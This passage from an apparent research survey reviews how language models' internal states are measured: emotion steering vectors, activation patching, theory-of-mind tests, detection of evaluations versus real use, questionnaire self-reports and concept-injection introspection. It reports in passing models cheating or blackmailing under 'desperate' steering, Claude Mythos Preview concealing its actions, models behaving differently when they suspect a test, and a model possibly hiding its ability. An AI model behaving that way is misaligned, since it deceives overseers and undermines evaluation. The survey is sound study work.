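Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, replied to Anthropic in June 2026. They argue that emotions have two core functions, which are to interpret situations according to context and to reorganise processing in response. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes persist throughout the episode. They see partial evidence of the first function in Claude. As for the second, they argue that the vectors influence output as any other feature of the context would, without reorganising attention, decision speed or motivation. They don't consider a body or conscious feeling necessary, and would accept evidence of sustained changes across several kinds of processing.

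Anthropic's own finding that the vectors are mostly local supports the claim about persistence. The claim about attention is less secure. It relies on each pass through the network having a fixed structure, which is true, but the amount of attention each token receives depends on the activations and could change under steering. A model can also vary how long it deliberates by writing more or less before it acts. An experimenter could test whether desperation narrows attention by steering the model toward desperation and then measuring its attention to threatening and neutral parts of the prompt.

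Goldenberg and Gross also object that human emotions lack consistent neural signatures, whereas Anthropic reports one consistent vector per emotion. But averaging over stories always produces one vector per emotion, no matter how much the individual cases vary. The vectors are therefore not evidence that Claude's states are uniform, or that they differ from human emotions in this respect.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors instead represent the situation a model is in. Stories about desperate people are also stories about people with few options left, so a vector made from them may represent both the emotion and the situation. Peiris cites Anthropic's published evaluation of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which steering towards either paranoia (an emotion) or perfectionism (a personality trait) made the model more careful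 about destructive actions. One explanation is that both put the model in a context that calls for caution. Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating under "desperate" steering, it would be odd for the model to cheat calmly, though people can be both desperate and methodical.

Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. If their activations stay flat while features for concealment are active, the vectors miss something important. That would limit their use for monitoring but wouldn't show what causes blackmail. A more direct test would use stories in which people with no options left stay calm and people with many options despair. Anthropic's stories used the same topics across emotions, but this doesn't separate desperation from a lack of options, because a writer asked for desperation will tend to take the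 character's options away.

### Patching that switches on a dormant pathway

Interventions can also mislead because patching a subspace, such as a single direction, can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2023 result by Makelov and colleagues showing this. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first records whether a prompt is a test, as 1 or −1, but no later layer uses it, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. Later layers do use the second entry, but it is 0 on every natural prompt.

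We now patch along the direction $\hat v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a test, at (1, 0), into an ordinary prompt, at (−1, 0). The difference is (2, 0) and its component along $\hat v$ is (1, 1), so the patched activation is (0, 1). The second entry has become active and the output changes, so the model appears to use information about testing along $\hat v$.

Patching the whole activation reveals the error, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves the second entry at 0 and has no effect. Patching each entry separately also reveals it, since in this example neither patch has any effect alone. A third sign is that the model never naturally produces the patched value of 1. In their state-tracking task, Shih and colleagues injected a real occurrence of the alternative state and found it as effective as their constructed edit, so a dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation there.

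### Redundant pathways that hide a dependence

Ablation can fail in the opposite way, when other pathways compensate for the one removed. Removing a direction at only one layer has the same risk, because later layers may recover the information from other tokens.

In one version of the state-tracking task, for example, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect of the edited bit. In the other version, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, but cutting four connections together removed 68.7%. Someone who had tested only single components in the second version might have concluded that the model had no particular route for this information.

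If ablating one component has no effect, that is evidence only that the model can work without that component. A stronger test is to ablate the information at every layer and token where it can be decoded, and to remove candidate components together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Shih and colleagues instead chose a set of four connections and confirmed its effect on new data. If removing components together has an effect, restoring one pathway at a time shows which pathways are enough on their own.

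### Mappings that fit an algorithm to anything

Some studies make a more ambitious claim, that a network implements a particular algorithm. They test it by looking for a mapping $\phi$ from activations to the algorithm's variables. The experimenter translates two activations with $\phi$, swaps the coordinates that stand for one variable, and translates back:

$$a' = \phi^{-1}\big( P\,\phi(a(x')) + (I - P)\,\phi(a(x)) \big),$$

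where $P$ selects the coordinates to swap. If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is ordinary subspace patching. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm can fit almost any network if the mapping $\phi$ is unrestricted. The proof mainly assumes that activations keep all information about the input and that every possible output has some activation that produces it. The mapping can then run the whole algorithm itself by identifying both inputs, working out the required answer, and choosing an activation that produces it.

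They also showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the shop. Ben gave the bag to". The proposed algorithm's only variable was the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, Pythia models with random weights scored 100%. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping fitted it almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training began. A linear mapping's score rose roughly as the model's ability improved, and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

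Running the same search on a random network is therefore a necessary control, as it is for probes. Testing the mapping on new data also helps. A flexible mapping tested by Sutter and colleagues failed on names that were not in its training data. The usual precaution is to restrict $\phi$ to linear functions, but this could miss a state that the network stores nonlinearly. That risk may be small in practice. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there was no known example of a pretrained large language model that represented a variable with a demonstrated causal role nonlinearly.

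The revision of Othello-GPT seems important because it left the editing method far less room to produce the result itself. The original edits used a flexible probe and repeated optimisation, while the revision added a fixed vector. Steering with a difference of means, as in the emotion study, leaves even less room because the researchers compute the vector from stories, without using the behaviour they later measure.

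## Inferring states from behaviour and self-ratings

Steering and patching require access to a model's activations. Outside researchers don't have this access for most leading models, so they can only send prompts and study the answers. They might set problems, vary the circumstances of a choice, or ask the model about itself. In each case, different internal processes could produce the same answer.

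How much a behaviour $B$ supports a state $S$ depends on how likely the behaviour would be without the state. By Bayes's rule,

$$\frac{P(S\mid B)}{P(\neg S\mid B)} = \frac{P(B\mid S)}{P(B\mid \neg S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)} .$$

A useful behavioural test is one that a model without the state would probably fail. Suppose a model that tracks other people's beliefs would pass a test 95% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds of belief tracking over memorisation by 9.5 if a model that had only memorised similar stories would pass 10% of the time, but by just 1.06 if that model would pass 90% of the time.

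### Problems about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to track what others think and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where Sally will look depends on where she believes the marble is, not on where it actually is. Language models usually answer correctly, but their training text contains many versions of this story, so they may have memorised the answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the psychologist Michal Kosinski tried to rule out memorisation. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new problems, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

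New stories prevent word-for-word recall, but a model could still have learned the plot. Tomer Ullman tested this by keeping the plot and removing the false belief. In one well-known problem, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects it to contain chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 solved many of the original problems but failed altered versions like this one.

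Failures are ambiguous too. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) warns that deliberately difficult problems may test general reasoning instead of theory of mind. A model might track beliefs well but miss the significance of the word "transparent" in a story. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) cite a study in which accuracy on such stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They also cite evidence that adults sometimes fail altered problems.

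Those scores are also out of date. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new problems based on Ullman's alterations, because newer models might have been trained on the originals. Models trained to reason at length were less affected by the changes. The researchers think these models find the right answer more reliably, and see no need to assume a new kind of social reasoning.

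De Haan and colleagues also adopt a stricter criterion, that no process simpler than theory of mind should explain success. Sahin and colleagues tested this inside a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using two comparison tasks that involve no minds. In one, a photograph shows an object that someone later moves, and the model must say where the object is in the photograph. In the other, a Python program copies a list and then changes the original. Like the theory-of-mind task, both require the model to distinguish an old record from the current state of the world.

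The researchers patched one attention head at a time and measured how much the answer changed. The heads that mattered for detecting an outdated record were largely the same across tasks, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code. When the researchers steered 22 of these heads on the belief problems, a direction computed from photograph problems shifted the model's preference between the two answers slightly more than one computed from belief problems (23.2 against 20.9 in the model's raw scores). The directions transferred less well to the other tasks. On the code problems, for example, the belief direction had 36% of the effect of the code direction.

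A correct answer about Sally is therefore weak evidence that the model has a mechanism specific to minds. But the researchers patched only the last token, so they could have missed earlier steps, such as working out that a character who looked away did not see the move. They leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs. A researcher who can see only a model's outputs can still give it false-photograph problems alongside the false-belief ones and check whether changes in wording affect both equally.

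### Telling tests from real use

In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC among nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models on the chat transcripts alone, and 24 beat chance. The best scored 0.714, below a human baseline of 0.819.

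Li and colleagues built a newer set of 746 transcripts and tested 12 models on it. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. Some of this performance could come from the mix of transcripts. Chats made up 76% of the evaluations but 56% of the real use, so labelling every chat an evaluation would score about 0.60.

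Writing style is another possible cue. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts that the same six models had generated. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and which model generated a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. If a test set pairs evaluations from one model with real conversations from another, a judge can therefore do well partly by recognising which model wrote each transcript. The effect remained when the judge rewrote up to nine of the final messages. The researchers recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the judge.

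The wording of the question also affects the model's answers. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind an interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. Needham and colleagues had chosen their questions for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that this fixed set could understate another model's AUROC by up to 0.08. They instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best combination from 20 questions for each model, then checked their choices on the rest.

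Any such question also puts the idea of a test into the prompt. This does not affect AUROC if it raises the scores of both kinds of transcript equally, but it may affect ambiguous conversations more. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers tested. A model that hid its ability would score below what it can detect.

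### Choices under different framings

Researchers can also check whether a model acts differently when a prompt resembles a test, without asking the model about tests. Nayan and colleagues added various sentences to 200 harmful requests and had another language model judge the answers of 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests and with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better when they know they are being tested.

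However, compliance fell even further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was *real*. If the models were behaving better because they thought they were being tested, this sentence should have raised compliance. Perhaps both sentences made the request sound more serious. Testing only the sentence about the grader would have misleadingly supported the first explanation.

The choice of scoring method can hide such effects. A keyword search detected a significant change in only one of 140 combinations of model and framing, while the language-model judge detected significant changes in 21. Nayan and colleagues also measured random variation in the procedure by running identical harmless prompts under both conditions. The average difference was only 0.14 percentage points.

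A model's choices can also show that it doesn't act on what it can work out. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes predicting what another agent will do from choosing a suitable response. Some open models predicted the other agent's behaviour well but responded to it poorly. Correct predictions are therefore not enough to support a claim about a state if the claim implies that the model will act on that state.

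### Questionnaires and what models do

Personality questionnaires seem to be an easier test. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave standard questionnaires to six base models and their post-trained versions. The post-trained models scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied about 40% less. This consistency could reflect a new disposition, or a way of talking about themselves that the models learned in post-training.

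To distinguish these explanations, the researchers compared the self-descriptions of 12 post-trained models with their behaviour on psychological tasks. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in people, which is about what chance would give. The researchers also told models to play an agreeable character. This strongly raised the models' self-rated agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to a user's opinion.

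The questionnaires might be part of the problem, because broad personality traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular gambling game. The researchers varied the sampling settings and system prompts, and correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across these variations. The models answered the questionnaire either earlier in the same conversation as the behavioural test or in a separate conversation.

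| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations | Agreement of the behaviour itself between the two setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column explains much of the pattern. Models were fairly consistent across both setups in how they described their tendency to give in to users (a correlation of 0.59), but the tendency itself changed when the questionnaire was in the conversation. The questions seem to have acted as an instruction, so the correlation of 0.47 largely reflects the questions' influence on behaviour. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between answers and behaviour in separate conversations. Adding personas made the answers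 steadier but did not restore the link in any of the other nine.

The negative correlations for stereotypes mean that the more firmly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more biased its associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show more of it. The answers therefore predict behaviour, but in the opposite direction from what a reader would assume.

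A questionnaire designed for language models did little better at comparing models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and reversed about half of the direct statements so that a model that agreed with everything would not score high. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary answers. The questionnaire was highly reliable, but its scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings.

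Noise in the human ratings capped the possible correlation at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait, but it does not explain the whole gap. Raters agreed most about how guarded models were, yet their ratings of this trait had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' self-descriptions. Wordiness had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models its confidence interval included zero. Self-described wordiness also barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

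Contreras also found that the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same habits (average correlation −0.07). Using another language model to validate the answers can also mislead. On a broad trait covering helpfulness and engagement, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with language-model ratings of behaviour and at 0.18 with human ratings. Language models may share ideas about what a good assistant is like, which could shape both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

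Questions about feelings or consciousness have these problems too, and post-training can also directly teach a model to affirm or deny having such states. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) cites a study in which models' answers on a welfare scale changed when the questions were reworded without changing their meaning. It also cites a study by Kaiser and Enderby in which models denied being sentient, and classifiers trained on their activations gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. But such a classifier can at best show that a denial matches what the model represents as true, and training may also have taught the model to represent it as true. Asking the base model the same questions can show whether the answer is new, but not which answer, if either, is correct.

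### Ratings compared with activations

Martorell and Bianchi tested self-ratings more directly by comparing them with activations from before and after the question. They used eight instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another language model playing the user. The topics ranged from houseplants to a rejected job application, and 40 of the conversations were meant to evoke particular states.

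For each model, the researchers built probes for wellbeing (happy or sad), interest, focus and impulsivity from responses written under contrasting instructions. After every turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. The original conversation continued without the question, so earlier questions could not affect later turns. Instead of sampling a single digit, they calculated the expected rating,

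$$r = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i\,p(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the probability the model gives to digit $i$. This picks up small changes that sampling would obscure.

They took the earlier probe score from the model's last response before the rating question, and the later one from the token where its answer begins. These positions differ in more than whether the question has been asked, so they also took a control score from the token where the model's next reply began in the original conversation. The later score and the control come from the same kind of token, and differ only in whether the rating question or the user's real next message came before it.

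The ratings and the earlier scores often moved in opposite directions. Over ten turns, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for all three fell. The table gives averages over the eight models. Each link is the change in the rating, in standard deviations, per standard deviation of the probe score, after adjusting for these trends. Each shift is the difference between the later score and the control, in standard deviations of the control.

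| Concept | Link with the earlier score | Link with the later score | Shift after asking about the state | Shift after asking about response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The rating had a significant positive link with the earlier score in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, and in those 13 the score explained an average of 2.0% of the rating's variance. The later score had such a link in 19 combinations, where it explained an average of 13.6%. These averages cover different combinations, but across all 32 the later score still explained more of the variance, 8.4% compared with 1.0%. Scores from the control position were no better than the earlier ones, so the stronger link appeared only after the question.

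Asking about a state moved its probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, but asking how long the last response had been moved it just as much, so the shift was not a reaction to emotional content. All the questions asked for only a single digit, and preparing to write a digit may be enough to change the score. A control question asking for the answer to a sum in the same format would help check this. Until then, it is safer to say that the question changes the measured state than the model's mood.

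The size of the shift does not explain the stronger link. Ratings of a state had only a weak link (0.01 to 0.07) with probe scores taken after the question about length. They followed the scores mainly when these were taken after the question about the state itself. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that even this link may be partly circular, because the activations that the probe reads also produce the rating. After a question about happiness, for example, a probe for happiness may partly detect that the model is about to write a high number.

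### What determines the number

Steering shows that these directions can affect the rating. Moving the activations towards a state raised its rating significantly in 25 of the 32 cases and lowered it in two. The researchers also steered the two smallest Llama models with 20 random directions of the same length. The probe's direction beat all of them in only four of eight cases.

The researchers also varied when they steered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering only the last response before the question moved that response's probe score by 9 to 16 times the score's usual standard deviation, but barely changed the rating. Steering from the question onwards produced between 68% and 104% of the effect of steering throughout. This is better evidence that the rating did not reflect the earlier state than the weak correlations are, because the researchers changed that state directly. However,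 it comes from one small model, and the changes were far larger than those that occur naturally.

The ratings were also unspecific. A rating was most strongly linked to the probe for its own concept in only 9 of the 32 cases, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the wellbeing rating had a link of 0.77 with the interest probe but only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The size of the links favoured the correct probe more than when the researchers shuffled the probes among concepts, so the match was not entirely random. Similarity between the probes explained little of the overlap.

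Another check is to have the model rate the user as well as itself. If a self-rating measures the model's own state, it should differ from the model's rating of the user. The association between self-ratings and ratings of the user ranged from 0.27 to 0.38, nearly as strong as the association between self-ratings and third-person ratings of "the assistant" (0.31 to 0.44). Much of a self-rating may therefore reflect the tone of the conversation.

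The question asked how the model felt "right now", but the earlier score came from its previous response, which might have weakened the links between the two. When Martorell and Bianchi also asked how the model had felt while writing that response, the links with the earlier score rose by at most 0.05 and stayed at or below 0.11.

### How far the result extends

A weak link with the earlier score could also mean that the probes are poor. Martorell and Bianchi checked them by telling the models to respond, for instance, as happily as possible, then removing the instruction and measuring the response. The scores moved in the right direction in all 32 cases, significantly in 31. This is good evidence that the probes detect the tone a response expresses. They could miss a state that never affected the tone, and a rating might conceivably track that state. But if a rating doesn't follow even the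 tone of the model's last response, researchers need other evidence before treating it as a measurement.

The results may not apply to every kind of self-rating. The study used one wording per concept and gave the models no chance to reason before answering. Martorell and Bianchi also cite work on confidence ratings in which models formed the relevant representation while answering a question and kept it until someone asked for a rating. A confidence rating may therefore reflect a representation that existed before the request.

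Larger models might also give better self-ratings. As models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, their self-ratings became easier to tell apart from their ratings of the user, but did not track the earlier score or match the right probe any better. These trends rest on only three Llama and four Gemma models, and the leading models are probably far larger. Anthropic found at most moderate correlations between some of its models' self-ratings and emotion probe scores, but it took those scores only after the question. Repeating the comparison with scores from before the question would show whether the ratings describe a state the models were already in.

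## Testing whether a model's reports depend on its internal states

Martorell and Bianchi had to estimate a model's state with probes before asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic removed that uncertainty by adding a known concept to a model's activations and then asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answers must come from the activations. Researchers broadly accept this inference but disagree about whether the process behind the answers counts as introspection.

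### Definitions of introspection

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposed what later researchers call the lightweight definition of introspection. Under this definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. This would include a self-report that a model inferred by rereading its own answers, as anyone else could.

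Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that the lightweight definition of introspection is too weak. They require the process behind a model's self-report to be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They found that models can seem to introspect about their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly they choose among likely tokens, under the lightweight definition and still fail the stricter one. A high temperature makes text more erratic, which an outsider can also see. Researchers use the term privileged access for access to information about a model's states that its input and output do not reveal.

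Lindsey sets four criteria for a report that shows introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy*: the description is true.
- *Grounding*: the description would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may just be repeating a phrase from training.
- *Internality*: the state influences the report inside the network, and not through text the model has already written. A model steered towards some topic may remark on its obsession after a few sentences, but it could have inferred this from those sentences.
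- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers a fact about its own state before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter makes the word "love" more likely and asks the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" without having registered anything.

Concept injection can test the first three criteria directly, but Lindsey argues for the fourth only indirectly. A tendency to say "love" does not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked whether there is an unexpected thought, so some further step must turn the concept's presence into an answer. Lindsey acknowledges that this argument does not demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

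Singh and colleagues have a similar requirement, which they call second-order computation. They point out that all of a network's computation uses its activations, so a report that depends on activations isn't necessarily introspective. For example, a model that classifies the sentiment of a review uses its own activations without introspecting. They compare the requirement to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. According to another philosophical tradition, people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Singh and colleagues accept that models could meet that standard more easily, and criticize only the stronger claim.

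### Concept injection step by step

Lindsey's main experiment has four steps.

1. Choose 50 words at random and ask the model to talk about each one. Record the activation just before the answer begins and, much as in Anthropic's emotion study, subtract the average for other words to get a vector $v_c$ for each concept $c$.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
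3. Add $\alpha v_c$ to the activations at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another model judge the answer. A success must say that there is an injected thought, name the right concept, make the claim before mentioning the concept, and be coherent.

The rule about order enforces internality, because the model has not yet written anything from which it could infer the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. No released model reported a thought on any of its 100 control trials. The other models succeeded less often, and their success rates did not closely follow general capability.

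In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model answered that it detected no injected thought, then remarked that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections instead produced garbled text or claims about dust in the surroundings. The results also depended on the explanation at the start of the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but Lindsey considered only 2 of the 50 trials suggestive of introspective awareness.

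Vectors with no known meaning also produced some reports. Random vectors produced reports only when they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. At twice the usual strength, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals. The words the model named in these cases followed no pattern. A model can therefore answer "yes" when no recognisable concept has been injected, although meaningful directions seem to help.

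### Replications in open models

Only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude, so other groups used models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected the 50 original concepts and 771 new ones into a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and a Llama model with 405 billion. They scored detection (saying that a thought had been injected) separately from identification (also naming the right one), and counted only coherent answers.

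In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the steering and asked the model about the injection. A transformer stores some results for each token, called keys and values, so that attention can use them at later tokens. Because the text was fixed and the steering had been removed, any effect on the answer had to come through these stored keys and values. They also measured the probability of "yes" directly, which reveals small changes that would rarely appear in sampled answers.

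| Model | Detection | Detection and identification | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not scored separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | 53.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) | 0 of 30 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 31.7% (layer 30) | 12.9% (layer 30) | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, no document | 0.3% | Tested separately | 0.2% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, document on introspection | 39.9% | Tested separately | 0.8% |

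The last two rows give the average probability of "yes" with and without an injection. The large Qwen model's 53.9% isn't comparable with Claude's 20%, because Claude's figure also requires the right name. The Qwen model's best identification rate comes from a layer where injection made many answers incoherent, so it is based on a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of trials. With 30 control trials, zero false positives is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

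The document in the last row explains how later tokens can access earlier activations, and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Results from the other prompts make it doubtful that the document helps by giving the model accurate information about itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues scored each prompt by balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. With the document, accuracy was 70% when the prompt included a correct statement that the researchers had changed the activations, and 84% when it included a false statement that they had fine-tuned the weights. Accuracy was also 84% with meaningless filler text in place of the document and a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

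The rise from 0.3% to 39.9% therefore shows that a single prompt can badly underestimate how much an injection affects a model's answers, but not that the model learned from the document how to inspect itself.

### A bias towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the answer was clearly no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the check with 20 questions and found little change on most of them. But when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, Qwen answered "yes" on 22.7% of steered trials.

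Questions that resembled the original prompt produced more false answers. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands, and would do so on half the trials. With a strong injection at layer 30, it answered that it could feel hands 29% of the time. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it answered "yes" 16.3% of the time. Detection rates for injected thoughts in the same range of layers and strengths were about 30% to 60%, so a bias specific to this kind of prompt could account for a substantial part of them.

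They also asked the steered model whether *another* model had received an injection. It had no evidence about this, but at many layers it said "yes" as often as it did about itself. In some early layers it said "yes" much more often about itself, and an earlier version of the paper took this as evidence of direct access to internal states. The researchers then noticed that the question about another model was much longer. When they made the question about the model itself equally long, it said "yes" less often. When they shortened the question about another model, it said "yes" much more often, though often still significantly less than it did to the original question about itself. They have since lost confidence in their earlier interpretation.

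Controls with obvious answers have a further weakness. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, which multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.399/0.601}{0.008/0.992} \approx 82 .$$

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, but even a strong general bias toward "yes" could have produced this result. If that probability started at one in a million, an injection that had the same effect as on the question about injection would still leave it below one in ten thousand. Questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than the question about injection.

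A better test compares odds, or uses control questions that start at a similar probability. *Introspection or entropy?* compares odds, testing whether injection also raises the score for "yes" on unrelated factual questions. It concludes that current open models fail both the internality and the metacognitive criteria.

Lederman and Mahowald's measurements are more favourable. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to intermediate layers, to see which answer was more likely at each layer. When their models answered "no" despite an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. On the unrelated questions, the ratio did not change or fell in most layers. This is good evidence against a general push towards "yes". However, they did not apply the lens to the questions about hands or the cow,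 where a bias was most apparent.

### Where the correct name comes from

Steering a model towards the concept of bread makes it more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has detected anything. Naming the concept correctly is therefore weak evidence of introspection, even when the model first says it has detected something. Lindsey agrees that the naming is unsurprising once the model has said "yes". Lindsey also tested whether the model said "yes" just to get a chance to mention the concept, using a version of the prompt that allowed it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of trials.

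Of the large Qwen model's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its mistakes should often have been related to that concept. Without any injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. "Apple" was also the large Llama model's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The remaining wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words. The judge counted even loosely related names as correct, so these figures may leave out some near misses.

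Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can report that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. Stopping the steering before the answer began had little effect on detection, but at layer 50 and above it greatly reduced how often the model mentioned the injected concept. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones, which appeared after about 12 words. Correct guesses took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for injections at layer 35. The model seems to claim a detection first and then, if steering continues for long enough, drift towards the right word.

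Another of their experiments is less convincing. When they replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept's name, such as "Bread", identification improved more than detection. But putting the answer in the prompt should make the concept easier to name under almost any theory.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the simplest effect of steering by asking for a number from a shuffled list of nine concepts. Because the answer was a digit, a tendency to say "death" would not help directly. They measured how much the model's choice $Y$ revealed about the injected concept $X$ by their mutual information,

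$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} ,$$

which is 0 if the two are unrelated and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if the choice is always correct. Near the end of the network it reached 1.66 bits under the best prompt, roughly as informative as narrowing the nine concepts down to three. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

This shows that specific information about the concept survives after steering stops. Lederman and Mahowald object that the information could survive without the model recognising it. A trace of "death" in the stored keys and values might draw attention to the matching item on the list, much as a mention of death in the text would. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also report that identification was best under a prompt where detection was at chance. Across all 24 prompts, detection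 and identification correlated at 0.68 in this model but did not correlate significantly in two larger ones.

### Injections and other unusual states

In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so we cannot tell from the model's answers which of the two it is responding to. Lindsey suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism.

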